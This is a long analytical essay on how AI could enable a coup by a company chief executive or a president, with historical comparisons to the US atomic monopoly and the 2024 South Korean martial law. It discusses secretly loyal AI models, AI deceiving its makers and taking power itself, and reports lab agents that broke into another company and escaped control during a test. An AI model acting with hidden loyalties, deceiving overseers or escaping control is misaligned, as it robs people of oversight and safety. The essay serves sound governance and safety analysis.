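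The potential revenue is enormous, because the world spends about $50 trillion a year on human labour, roughly half its total output, by the estimates that Davidson and colleagues use. They also cite a rough calculation that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after mass production. But no robot can yet do everything a human worker can, and an industrial base on this scale would need land, electricity, raw materials and permits. Obtaining these would give a government time to react, unless it welcomed the investment.

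A company might not need weapons. If it kept growing faster than the rest of the country, it could eventually own most of the country's resources and become the de facto government, possibly without breaking a law. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers a more extreme case, in which a single company outgrows the whole world economy, and calls this less likely than a country doing so "but strikingly plausible". Wealth alone would not make the company a ruler while the state could still tax it, regulate it and enforce judgments against it. To escape those checks, it would have to buy the politicians or defeat the police.

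### Relying on Claude for protection from Claude

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk in the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, uses a simpler argument to identify a similar danger. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026), Cotra starts by observing that police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. In the same way, people will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI: to patch software before attackers exploit it, detect fraud, filter propaganda and stop assassinations by drone.

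This is less worrying while several labs sell roughly equivalent systems. For the last couple of years, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another. But if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months becomes a much larger lead in capability. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that the company then in front would quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'. Everyone else's systems might be useless against it. If that company were Anthropic, society might have to rely on Anthropic's own model, Claude, for protection against that same model.

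The company could use that position in two ways. It could sell its AI to the police and the armed forces, which would come to depend on it completely. If the AI obeyed the chief executive instead of the normal chain of command, the government would in effect be full of foreign double agents. Or the company could keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. The first resembles the procurement route, and the second resembles the private army. But Cotra's scenario requires no elaborate plot, because officials with no other defence would buy the AI themselves.

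One remedy would be to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra says that this would be hard to engineer and that a closer race would leave less time to make AI safe. She is more interested in two rules that governments could impose. One would require AI companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally. The other would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them differently. An independent body would have to verify compliance with both rules.

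The first rule would largely end exclusive access, but it would also put every dangerous capability on the market. Davidson and colleagues instead propose sharing strategic advice widely, giving strong hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems, and having several government bodies supervise military research. Their approach is harder to administer than selling everything to anyone, but safer. The second rule targets secret loyalties. It depends on whether inspectors can find what a stronger AI has hidden, so a government would need them in place before one lab got far ahead.

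A commenter using the name Linch replied that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely. This would give the executive branch great control over what frontier models are trained to value and when companies release them, which he called concerning for its own reasons. Forethought's note on world government also predicts that the state will step in, probably in haste, if a private lab gets close to AGI. The Pentagon was already using legal pressure against Anthropic in 2026. If Linch is right, the company scenario would usually turn into the government one before the chief executive could take power. But the government has to notice the danger in time, and in Cotra's first case the police and soldiers who would enforce nationalisation already depend on the company's AI.

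### What the company still lacks

A chief executive with the best AI in the world would still need force, territory, the obedience of officials and the public, and recognition as the country's ruler. A government can obstruct his attempts to gain each of these.

Until the chief executive controls armed force, the police could arrest him within hours if they had evidence of a crime. Once he has corrupted the army's machines, arresting him may not be enough, because the machines could act on orders he has already given. The armed forces would have to withdraw them and replace their software, using a supplier he had not compromised. This could take months and leave the country exposed to its rivals.

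The chief executive's data centres and factories stand on *territory* that the state controls. Troops or police could occupy them in a day or two, and his lawyers could challenge the seizure only afterwards. Officials could also cut off the electricity, which might take hours, or longer at sites with their own generators. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, notes that relatively few large data centres hold the great majority of the world's AI computing power. It lists switching off chips as a last resort in an international agreement to halt dangerous development. A single government could also switch off a rebellious company's chips.

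Switching off the chips would also stop everything else running on them, possibly including hospital and police systems, and it would not destroy the model. Barnett explains that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few can run it. Nobody can yet verify that a company has deleted every copy. Still, a copy on a few hidden chips would give the chief executive only a handful of AI workers, far fewer than the millions he would need to run enough factories to equip an army.

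Denying the chief executive *obedience* is harder once officials rely on his products. A minister could order departments to stop using them, but this would disrupt the departments' work if no other product worked as well. Antitrust law could prevent such dependence, but a lawsuit lasting several years would do little if the company pulled ahead in a few months. New legislation can also take years. Davidson and colleagues add that legislative and executive powers are seldom designed for use against one company, that the company could challenge their use in court, and that blocking a political decision is often much easier than getting one made. The company could also campaign for itself. Barnett cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting its critics.

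The government can refuse *recognition* faster than anything else. If the president, the legislature or senior generals survive and can broadcast, they can deny the usurper's claim within minutes. That matters because, in the account of coups that Davidson draws on, soldiers try to join whichever side they expect to win, and a chief executive holds no public office that would make them expect him to win. He would have to capture or silence the legitimate leaders at once, which is why the drones in the robot-army scenario attack officials first.

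Arrest and seizure are quick but usually require evidence of a crime or an obvious emergency, while antitrust action and legislation require neither but are slow. Davidson and colleagues point out that planting a secret loyalty may not be illegal in itself, in which case lawmakers would have to ban it before its discovery could justify an arrest. The government can see the robot factories, but until the last stage they are grounds only for a lawsuit. To use its faster powers in time, a government must know what is happening inside the lab. Barnett recommends mandatory reports on AI capabilities and incidents, protection for whistleblowers and possibly resident inspectors like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses. He wants to preserve the option of halting dangerous AI, but the same measures would help against a coup.

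In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident gives some idea of what a lab's agents can reach without legal authority. But no person was seizing power, investigations followed, and breaking into a company's computers is far easier than governing a country. The agents had also escaped OpenAI's control, which should discourage any chief executive from risking prison on the assumption that such agents will obey him.

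Davidson told AXRP that there are considerations on both sides when comparing company and executive coups. In a note comparing a private company, a government project and an international consortium, Forethought judges the company least likely to become a world government, because its home state starts with far more force and can monitor it or take it over. That reasoning is persuasive if AI progresses slowly enough for officials to understand it, or if several labs remain similarly capable. It is much weaker if one lab pulls far ahead within months. In most other circumstances a president has the easier task, since he can lose a court case or an election and try again, while a chief executive whose AI is found to be secretly loyal to him will probably not get a second chance.

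### Would a company usurper last as long?

If the chief executive wins anyway, he holds the same state powers as a president who has seized power, and either can use AI to replace striking workers and officials who resign. A lasting difference between them could come only from legitimacy, the habits of the institutions they take over, the attitude of other countries or control over how the AI is retrained.

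A president has more legitimacy than a chief executive who used drones to seize power. Many people will accept the president's orders simply because he won an election, while the chief executive can expect more strikes, resignations and leaks. These would hurt him badly in the first months, while he still needed people to run the power stations and collect taxes, but less as machines took over that work. Legitimacy therefore matters much less to a ruler who seizes power late in the process of automation than to one who seizes it early.

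Ministries, courts and police forces already have routines for obeying a president, but a chief executive would have to persuade their staff to accept him. This may take less time than it seems. Davidson told AXRP that once everyone believes the armed forces support a new regime, the rest of society has an incentive to work within it, and the remaining task is largely to settle who reports to whom. If the chief executive came to power through secretly loyal AI, the automated parts of the state would already obey him. Human officials would adjust more slowly, so the president's advantage here would also shrink as AI replaced them.

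Foreign governments would have a better excuse to oppose a company usurper. They could refuse to recognise him, freeze the country's assets and shelter the government he had overthrown. In a note on government AGI projects, Forethought points out that other countries could threaten war, or withhold components needed to make chips, to force a leading project to share its model. If foreign leaders were willing to make them, the same threats would work equally well on a chief executive who had become the government and a president who had abolished elections. Many leaders would probably deal with whoever controlled the country, especially if he had the strongest AI. Rulers might even sign treaties against interference, which Davidson and colleagues suggest AI could make permanent.

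Retraining could favour the chief executive. AI systems need replacing, and whoever trains the replacements decides whom they will obey. The chief executive already runs that process and knows what his company has hidden in the models. A president who relies on a lab or an agency must trust whoever runs it, and Reeves shows how that could go wrong. The president can remove this disadvantage by putting people he trusts in charge of training, although he may not be able to tell whether the existing models will cooperate.

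AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that anyone who had built a secretly loyal AI, including a chief executive, should fear that it was secretly loyal to itself. Davidson replied that the company could have much better tests than outsiders, and that teaching an AI to deceive other people need not make it disloyal to its maker. But he accepted that a plotter would probably have to deploy his AI in the military faster than he otherwise would, and that fear of losing control of it might hold him back. Davidson and colleagues warn that a coup carried out with deceptive AI might last only until the AI took power for itself, and a president who used the same systems would run the same risk.

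None of these differences gives the president a permanent advantage. He would be harder to remove than the chief executive in the early period, while the state still ran on human labour and officials could choose whether to cooperate. After that, the two rulers would have much the same police, army and AI, and their opponents would face much the same obstacles to removing them.

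## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949: a decisive weapon in state hands without a coup

From July 1945, when American scientists tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own, only the United States government had nuclear weapons. No president or general used them to take over the country, and anyone who expects a government to turn a decisive technology on its own people has to explain why none did. President Truman's party lost both houses of Congress in November 1946, and in 1948 he faced an election that most pollsters expected him to lose. In January 1953 he handed the presidency to a Republican.

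### Half a million workers and an uninformed Congress

The project that built the bomb had very little democratic oversight. Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, told President Roosevelt in December 1942 that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would ruin the project's secrecy. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes what followed in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013). Roosevelt paid for the early research out of discretionary funds, and officials rebuffed members of Congress who asked where so much money was going. These included Truman, then a senator, and Representative Albert Engel, who threatened to raise the matter on the floor of the House. Officials eventually told a few politicians about the project and expected them to approve the money and keep their colleagues quiet. Fewer than a dozen people handled wartime policy on the bomb.

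Bush had guessed that the project would cost $400 million. By the end of 1945 the government had spent $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which takes its figures from the official history. More than four-fifths went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb, accounted for about 4%.

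The plants also needed most of the project's workers. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report used in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Turnover was so high that contractors hired about 610,000 people by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that they had hired roughly half a million by August 1945, or about one American in 250, though he may be counting some people twice.

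The project could not have continued without its large workforce, but secrecy weakened this check on its leaders, even without automation. The vast majority of workers didn't know what they were making, so they could not object to it. About a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left in an average month, and three resigned for every one the managers dismissed. They gave reasons such as illness, poor conditions or a better job. Some scientists in Chicago did know about the bomb, and tried to open a discussion about using it on Japan when its original purpose had been to deter Germany. The people in charge never took their proposals seriously.

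### Civilian control and the death penalty

The workforce had more influence once the project was no longer secret. In late 1945 the army backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have given soldiers a large say over atomic energy. Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against it, Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, objected to the small role McMahon's bill gave the military and to civilian custody of the weapons. Congress passed the bill anyway, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

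In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians. The president chose them with the Senate's consent and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission owned all the country's fissionable material and every plant capable of producing enough of it for a bomb. Private companies could run those plants under contract but had to submit to frequent inspections. The commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. He could also order it to deliver weapons to the armed forces.

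Congress set up a joint committee to oversee the commission, with nine members from each chamber, of whom no more than five could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation, and some have called it one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress. It also had exclusive access to the information behind its decisions, so most members of Congress had to rely on what it told them.

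The same law restricted all data on making or using atomic weapons unless the commission decided that publication was safe. The FBI had to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who wanted access. Anyone who passed on the data intending to injure the United States could face execution if the jury recommended it.

The army held the bomb until the commission took over at the start of 1947, more than a third of the way through the monopoly. Civilians then kept almost the entire stockpile for the rest of Truman's presidency. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry Wellerstein began for the website The President and the Bomb, attributes civilian custody to fear that the military would use the weapons prematurely.

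### Aschenbrenner's case for a government chain of command

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the atomic precedent to argue that superintelligence belongs under government control. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of AGI project. He presents this mainly as a prediction rather than a recommendation, though he also thinks a government project is the only sane option. He doesn't expect the government to nationalise the labs outright, but thinks they might more or less voluntarily merge into a joint venture that works with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

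His political argument starts from the idea that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful military weapon. Democracies have decided that elected governments should control the military, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the chief executive of an AI lab. He thinks that if private labs build superintelligence, one of their leaders could plausibly overthrow the US government without the employees' help, because AI would by then have replaced most of them.

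He calls his case for the state Burkean, meaning that he trusts institutions that have survived long use. The US military could already seize power if it wanted to. Courts, laws, checks and balances and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented this, and nobody proposes giving private companies nuclear arsenals as a further safeguard. He writes that the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed the first time they were tested. He is probably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

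The events of 1946 support Aschenbrenner on the strength of those institutions. Congress rejected the bill the army preferred and took control of the bomb from the general who had built it, and he complied. They also show that a government can use private contractors on a huge scale without letting any of them own the result. Aschenbrenner admits that his own project would be far more private. The companies in his joint venture would build and run the AI, whereas no American company may possess a finished nuclear weapon.

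Soviet agents deeply infiltrated the Manhattan Project, which counts against his argument that only a government could keep the models from Chinese spies. As Wellerstein puts it, the project's secrecy kept out Congress and the American public but not Stalin. A private project might have leaked even more, but no company had a bomb, so the atomic case can't show whether a company would have been a worse owner.

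Aschenbrenner faults the Manhattan Project for being kept secret from Congress and the vice president, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of an AGI project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how such a project might work, goes further. It warns that traditional checks and balances were not designed for superintelligence, and recommends mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command so that no single person or group can use the technology unchecked.

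The nuclear chain of command is an odd model for preventing an executive coup. It is meant to stop a general, a submarine captain or a contractor from using a weapon without authority, but the president needs nobody's approval to order a launch. A similar arrangement for AGI would help against a disloyal lab executive or an official like Reeves in the Project Prometheus scenario. It would not prevent an executive coup, because the person attempting one would be at the top of the chain.

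Aschenbrenner relies on other institutions, including the generals, to restrain the president. But if automation lets a chief executive do without employees, it could also let a president do without generals. He applies this point only to labs, in a footnote. His argument is therefore strongest for a period when AI is already a decisive weapon but people still run the army.

### A weapon and a workforce

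In 1974, while Congress was considering whether to impeach him, President Nixon told reporters that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. He resigned that year. Although his arsenal could destroy the Soviet Union, he could not use it to win votes in the Senate, find out what the investigators knew or replace the officials who had refused to obey him, nor could he plausibly threaten to bomb Washington while trying to govern from it.

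A bomb cannot watch a population, arrest anyone, collect taxes or staff a ministry. Even a president willing to use one on an American city would need police officers to control the others. This is probably the main reason the monopoly posed so little danger at home. AGI might do much of the work of policing and administration, or direct machines that could. In the executive coup scenario, the executive uses AGI for lawsuits, surveillance and election campaigns, which would have been more useful to Nixon than missiles.

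The comparison is less one-sided on production. Aschenbrenner imagines a core team of a few hundred researchers, smaller than the scientific staff at Los Alamos. But he also expects a trillion-dollar computing cluster, and people would have to build its data centres, power stations and chip factories, as they built Oak Ridge and Hanford. They would have many opportunities to notice a project that large. AGI would reduce the need for workers mainly after it was running, whereas the bomb never did, because each new one required more uranium or plutonium from plants that still needed operators.

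Soviet spies obtained American bomb designs, but by one estimate that Wellerstein mentions, the Soviet Union still needed some 600,000 people to turn them into a bomb. Someone who stole a finished AI model would need only the chips to run it, so a government might lose its lead in AGI sooner than the United States lost its lead in nuclear weapons. But the government might instead keep its lead longer if the AI could speed up its own development, which a stockpile of bombs could not do.

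Congress did not pass its rules until almost a year after Hiroshima, but the delay did little harm at home because a half-built bomb is useless. A half-finished AGI could already write software, hack or advise on strategy, so whoever ran the programme could use it against the people still drafting the law. Hadshar and Davidson's worry about a single project with no rivals to expose it would be most serious in the months before the law passed.

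Some critics of Aschenbrenner doubt that the government would need a monopoly. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that he compares AGI secrets to the blueprints of bombers and submarines, although much of the supply chain for those is private and open. The military might protect its own uses of AI without controlling the whole industry. If AGI turns out to be "intelligence on tap", more like a utility than a single all-powerful machine, other people will have it too. The atomic monopoly would then be a poor guide to the future, and it would make the future look safer than it is only if the state did end up with exclusive access.

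### Did the bomb make presidents more powerful?

Nobody used the bomb to seize power, but some writers think it changed the government anyway. In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills argues that in earlier wars the American government suspended parts of the Constitution only until peace returned. After 1945, he says, the emergency continued because the government now had a great secret to protect. It classified more information than it had during the war, tightened security clearances and loyalty tests, and expanded surveillance. The Manhattan Project, with its unaccountable money and its general outside the normal chain of command, became the model, and in his view the project's success seemed to justify its methods.

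Presidents also gained the authority to start a nuclear war without asking anyone, on the grounds that a Soviet attack would leave no time for consultation. Wills believes this authority to act alone spread to ordinary war. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, Congress would readily have authorised American intervention, but Secretary of State Dean Acheson advised Truman not to ask, because asking would weaken the president's power to act at once.

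One of Wills's examples shows how secrecy can silence well-informed critics. Before the Gulf War, Admiral William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee that sanctions on Iraq should be given more time. The next day, by Wills's account, Secretary of State James Baker dismissed his opinion because Crowe no longer had clearance to read the cables.

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of aesthetics, makes a more philosophical argument in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She calls nuclear weapons "out-of-ratio" because they let a few people kill a very large number. She says a democracy used to need the consent of both Congress and the people who had to do the fighting before it could fight a major war. She told Harvard Magazine, in *Nuclear Weapons Are Incompatible With the U.S. Constitution and Democracy*, that soldiers often withhold their consent. About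 250,000 men deserted from the Confederate army, and after the First World War Churchill complained that the soldiers would not let him intervene in Russia. A nuclear weapon gives one leader the force of thousands of soldiers. Davidson and colleagues make much the same argument about AI and soldiers, but extend it from killing to government as a whole.

Reviewers have raised serious objections to both books. Reviewing *Bomb Power* in the London Review of Books, Stephen Holmes complains that Wills attributes too much to the bomb. Presidents gained enormous power over the economy during the Depression, before anyone had conceived of the bomb, and America's rise as a world power gave them more. Holmes also thinks that Congress still mattered, since it blocked Obama from bringing Guantánamo detainees to the United States for trial, and that several presidents escalated conflicts because they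 feared their opponents would call them weak. He adds that the authority to launch a nuclear strike has been of little use to presidents, beginning with Truman in Korea.

Wills himself mentions that Truman wanted to seize the country's steel mills. Truman seized them in 1952, during the Korean War, but returned them after the Supreme Court ruled against him.

Coffey (2011) makes a similar objection, quoting Alexander Hamilton's eighteenth-century remark that war tends to strengthen the executive at the legislature's expense. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment asked in 2010 whether secrecy, foreign interference and abuse of executive orders would end if every nuclear weapon disappeared. He evidently doubted it, since recent governments had adopted the same practices to fight terrorism. Other reviewers were harsher. The historian Robert Westbrook, in *Arming the president* (2010), called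 the book something of a dud, and the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, reviewing it for Truthdig, listed factual errors from its first 26 pages.

The President and the Bomb notes that the 1946 Act covers the manufacture and custody of nuclear weapons, not their use. Congress never gave the president sole launch authority in that law, although Wills treats it as the source of the president's sole authority over the bomb and many others cite it as the only statutory basis. The authority became established without the Act, which may be more worrying than if Congress had debated the question and agreed.

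Scarry's critics mostly accept her description of the danger. The historian Richard Rhodes reviewed her book for the New York Times (reprinted by Business Standard as *Absolute power*). He found useful insights but was not persuaded overall, partly because Congress had long ago ceded most of its war powers and the end of the draft had removed the citizens' veto. *Bomb Control* (2015), in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that the rush to launch is a policy choice. If the United States took its land-based missiles off high alert, a president would have hours or days to consult others, and the submarines could still retaliate.

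These objections greatly weaken the claim that the bomb created the modern presidency, but they leave a narrower claim in place. The 1946 Act created a new system of secrecy and clearances, and sole authority to start a nuclear war could not have existed before nuclear weapons. Both gave presidents more power without requiring anyone to break the law.

### The checks ended before the powers did

The atomic monopoly counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that a state that adds a decisive technology to its other powers will find it easy to seize control. The American government had the weapon, the police, the courts and the army, and its leaders still had to win elections. But nobody tried to seize power, so we can't tell from this case how an attempt would have gone. The monopoly was also weaker than it sounds, because the wartime plants and staff declined after 1945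 and the programme languished until the late 1940s. Above all, the bomb left the president as dependent as ever on people who could refuse him, so this period did not test the critics' fear of a technology that would end that dependence.

The case shows that powers a president acquires legally can outlast the checks on them. The secrecy system and sole launch authority have both survived into the present century, but the checks that Congress built alongside them fared worse. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the military took custody of nearly all the weapons. Congress abolished the commission in the 1970s and the joint committee soon afterwards, although other agencies and committees took over their work. The case can't show how long a usurper would keep power, because nobody seized it.

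The Soviet test ended the monopoly but did not weaken the president's control of the bomb. It strengthened the case for letting one person decide whether to use it, since an enemy with nuclear weapons might leave only minutes to respond. Davidson and colleagues hope that other countries could stop a ruler from making AI-based power permanent, but a foreign rival with AGI might instead give a president a strong excuse for keeping emergency powers.

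## Emergency rule in South Korea and El Salvador: one decree failed, one lasted

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to stop the legislature from working. The decree collapsed in about six hours. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's government obtained a state of exception in March 2022, and the legislature has renewed it ever since. Both men were sitting presidents who commanded the army and the police under constitutions that allowed emergency rule, and neither relied on advanced AI.

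### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law in a war or a similar emergency, but he must lift it if a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members demand it. Yoon's opponents controlled the Assembly, so to keep martial law in force he had to stop them from getting 151 members into the chamber to vote against it. *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea* (Won, 2024), which a law professor in Seoul published two weeks after the declaration, gives a timeline of the night.

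Yoon announced martial law on live television at 10:28 p.m., complaining that the Assembly had started 22 impeachment motions against officials and cut his budget. Just beforehand, he had called in the prime minister and nine other ministers, but the Constitutional Court later found that he gave them no real chance to state their views. According to Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, the prime minister and the ministers concerned did not sign the declaration.

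Legislators and ordinary citizens began to gather at the Assembly, where about 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances. The court found that Yoon called the national police chief six times, and that the chief ordered a complete blockade. Some legislators climbed over the walls, but others never got in.

Special forces were supposed to arrive by helicopter, but the pilots needed permission to cross Seoul's airspace. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused the first request at 10:46 because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. Won (2025) estimates in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* that his three refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes, until 11:40.

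Other troops were coming by road. The first left at about 11:10, according to Segye Ilbo's *서강대교 넘지마라” 조성현 대령 결국 재판행…내란 혐의*, and at about 11:17 Colonel Cho Sung-hyun told more units to collect their batons and follow. At 11:25 the army chief, Park An-su, became martial law commander. His first decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and placed the media under military control.

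By about midnight more than 200 soldiers had landed on the Assembly grounds. Staff blocked the doors with whatever they could find. At about 12:45 a.m. soldiers broke second-floor windows and climbed in, and the staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers. Television and YouTube showed all this live. Elsewhere, about 300 soldiers had taken control of the National Election Commission, where they confiscated the duty officers' phones and photographed the computer system without a warrant.

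At 1:01 a.m. the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. They had 39 more votes than they needed, so the blockade would have worked if it had kept out another 40 members.

The soldiers soon began to leave, but Yoon did not announce that he would lift martial law until 4:27. The vote alone could not force him to lift it. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* notes that a South Korean president ignored a similar resolution in 1952. An officer who overheard Yoon's calls to Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, testified that Yoon wanted the troops to keep trying to get inside even if the motion passed. Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration* reports that, according to the officer, Yoon also said he could declare martial law two or three more times. If the testimony is accurate, the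 soldiers' withdrawal probably mattered as much as the vote.

### What the commanders heard and did

Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who headed the Army Special Warfare Command, told the Assembly that Yoon had ordered him by secure phone to "drag out the people inside". The Korea Times (2025) contrasted this with former defence minister Kim Yong-hyun's testimony that he had been talking about *yowon*, or personnel, not legislators. JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025) reported that Yoon also denied giving the order. The Constitutional Court rejected these denials and found that Yoon gave the order because the Assembly did not yet have enough members present to pass the resolution.

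Other officers described similar instructions. The commander of a special forces unit testified that Kwak told him "the number must not exceed 150", according to Asia Business Daily's *Sixth Impeachment Trial at the Constitutional Court* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies* reported that a brigade commander said Kwak called him between 12:50 and 1:00 a.m., passed on the president's order to break down the door, and suggested cutting off the electricity if necessary. Lee Jin-woo has been less consistent. He testified that Yoon told him to break down the door and drag people out, but Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that he later said he could not remember any order to arrest legislators.

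Kwak passed the order on but didn't insist on it. When commanders at the scene told him "We cannot proceed", he halted the entry and had them stay where they were, according to The Korea Times (2024). Kim Hyung-ki, one of the battalion commanders, later told the criminal court, "I do not pledge loyalty to individuals." According to Asia Business Daily, he said he was loyal to the organisation, which had given him the task of protecting the nation and its people.

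Won lists several officials who refused more directly. All seven members of the Defense Counterintelligence Command's legal office objected to seizing the election commission's servers. Another military lawyer, Ryu Ga-young, advised the army's First Corps that an order to set up a joint situation room with the police was illegal. The corps sent no troops, although others did. Yoon telephoned Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the National Intelligence Service, and told him to help arrest politicians, but Hong ignored the instruction. The police chief, Cho Ji-ho, sent officers to the Assembly but did not arrest legislators or trace the politicians, journalists and judges on a list he had received.

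Prosecutors have since challenged two of these stories. In September 2025 the defence ministry gave Colonel Cho a medal for telling troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge on their way to the Assembly. In August 2026 a special prosecutor charged him with playing an important role in the insurrection. According to Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops*, investigators have evidence that he first told the waiting units to go in and remove people, and didn't tell them to stay at the bridge until about 1 a.m. According to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, an earlier special prosecutor had judged the same conduct passive or a refusal and had not charged him.

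The new prosecution team suspects that Cho changed his mind only after the vote. He denies every charge. At his first hearing, on 12 November, his lawyers argued that he had found it hard to judge which parts of his orders were unlawful (OhmyNews, *'내란 가담 안했다'는 조성현에게 재판장이 건넨 질문*). The team also charged Hong (정, 2026, *‘체포 지시 폭로’ 홍장원·‘서강대교 회군’ 조성현…내란 혐의로 재판행*).

Many commanders obeyed in part, so Forethought's claim that they refused their orders is too simple. Kwak relayed an order and then let it lapse, and the police chief sealed the gates but made no arrests. Everyone who testified about his own reluctance had a strong reason to exaggerate it, and some may have been waiting to see who would win. But half-hearted obedience was enough to defeat a plan that had to succeed within about two and a half hours. The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to resistance by citizens and the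 "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police.

Yoon's side may have anticipated this problem. According to Financial News, a special prosecutor alleges that the counterintelligence command screened generals between March and September 2024 and excluded opponents of martial law from promotion. The screening allegedly assumed that the commanders who later led the operation would keep their posts. If the allegation is true, the plotters had months to choose compliant commanders but still could not rely on those commanders' subordinates.

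### Yoon's removal and the trials

Most members of Yoon's party left the chamber before the first impeachment vote on 7 December, and the motion failed. A second motion passed a week later with 204 votes, suspending Yoon from office. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him on 4 April 2025.

In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. The judges considered the decisive act to be sending the army to stop the Assembly from working, as Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains. They did not treat an unlawful declaration of martial law alone as insurrection. The same court sentenced the former defence minister to 30 years and the police chief to 12, even though the chief had not carried out the arrests. It acquitted two other defendants because prosecutors had not proved that they shared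 Yoon's purpose. According to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*, the judges spared Yoon the death penalty partly because the plan was not very sophisticated and someone had tried to limit the use of live ammunition and direct force.

In September, five military commanders received prison terms of nine to 18 years, and Kwak's was the shortest (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). In October, a court acquitted two former generals accused of planning martial law at a fast-food restaurant (The Korea Herald, *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint*, 2026).

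The main case against Yoon is still open, and an appeals court will rule on his life sentence on 26 January 2027, according to Anews' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026). In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate sentence for offences that included falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest. ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) gives that term as seven years, though some later coverage gives it as eight.

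On 19 November the Supreme Court overturned part of the conviction of Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister. It ruled by nine votes to three that prosecutors had not proved he meant to help Yoon when he proposed a cabinet meeting. It upheld the finding that he had discussed cutting off water and electricity to critical media outlets. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that some leaders of the ruling Democratic Party, which had opposed Yoon, then threatened to seek the chief justice's impeachment. This puts pressure on the courts that held Yoon to account.

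### El Salvador's monthly renewals

In February 2020, when his opponents held most of the seats in El Salvador's legislature, Bukele also took armed soldiers into the chamber to demand approval of a security loan. The soldiers obeyed him, but the legislators did not approve the loan that day.

A year later his party, New Ideas, won 56 of the Assembly's 84 seats. On its first day, 1 May 2021, the new Assembly dismissed the five judges of the Constitutional Chamber, the country's highest constitutional court, along with the attorney general. In August it forced judges to retire at 60 or after 30 years of service, which affected roughly a third of the judiciary. In September the replacement judges ruled that a president could seek a second consecutive term, although lawyers had long read the constitution as forbidding it.

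Bukele therefore had a friendly legislature and constitutional court before he asked for emergency powers. Gangs killed 87 people in three days in late March 2022, and the Assembly approved a state of exception on 27 March. It suspended detainees' rights to know why they were arrested and to have a lawyer, and let the police hold people for 15 days instead of three before taking them to a judge. Each decree lasts 30 days, but the Assembly has extended the state of exception more than 50 times.

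By the end of 2025 El Salvador's government had reported more than 90,000 arrests, or about one for every 70 inhabitants. Bukele said in late 2024 that the authorities had released about 8,000 innocent people. Human rights groups have counted more than 400 deaths in custody.

The government made so many arrests mainly by lowering the standard of proof. Police and soldiers detained people because of tattoos or anonymous tips, and police representatives complained that their superiors set arrest quotas. Legislators then allowed prosecutors to try as many as 900 defendants together. El Salvador processed more cases by spending less time on each one, though a country with too few detectives, prosecutors and judges could also use AI to process more.

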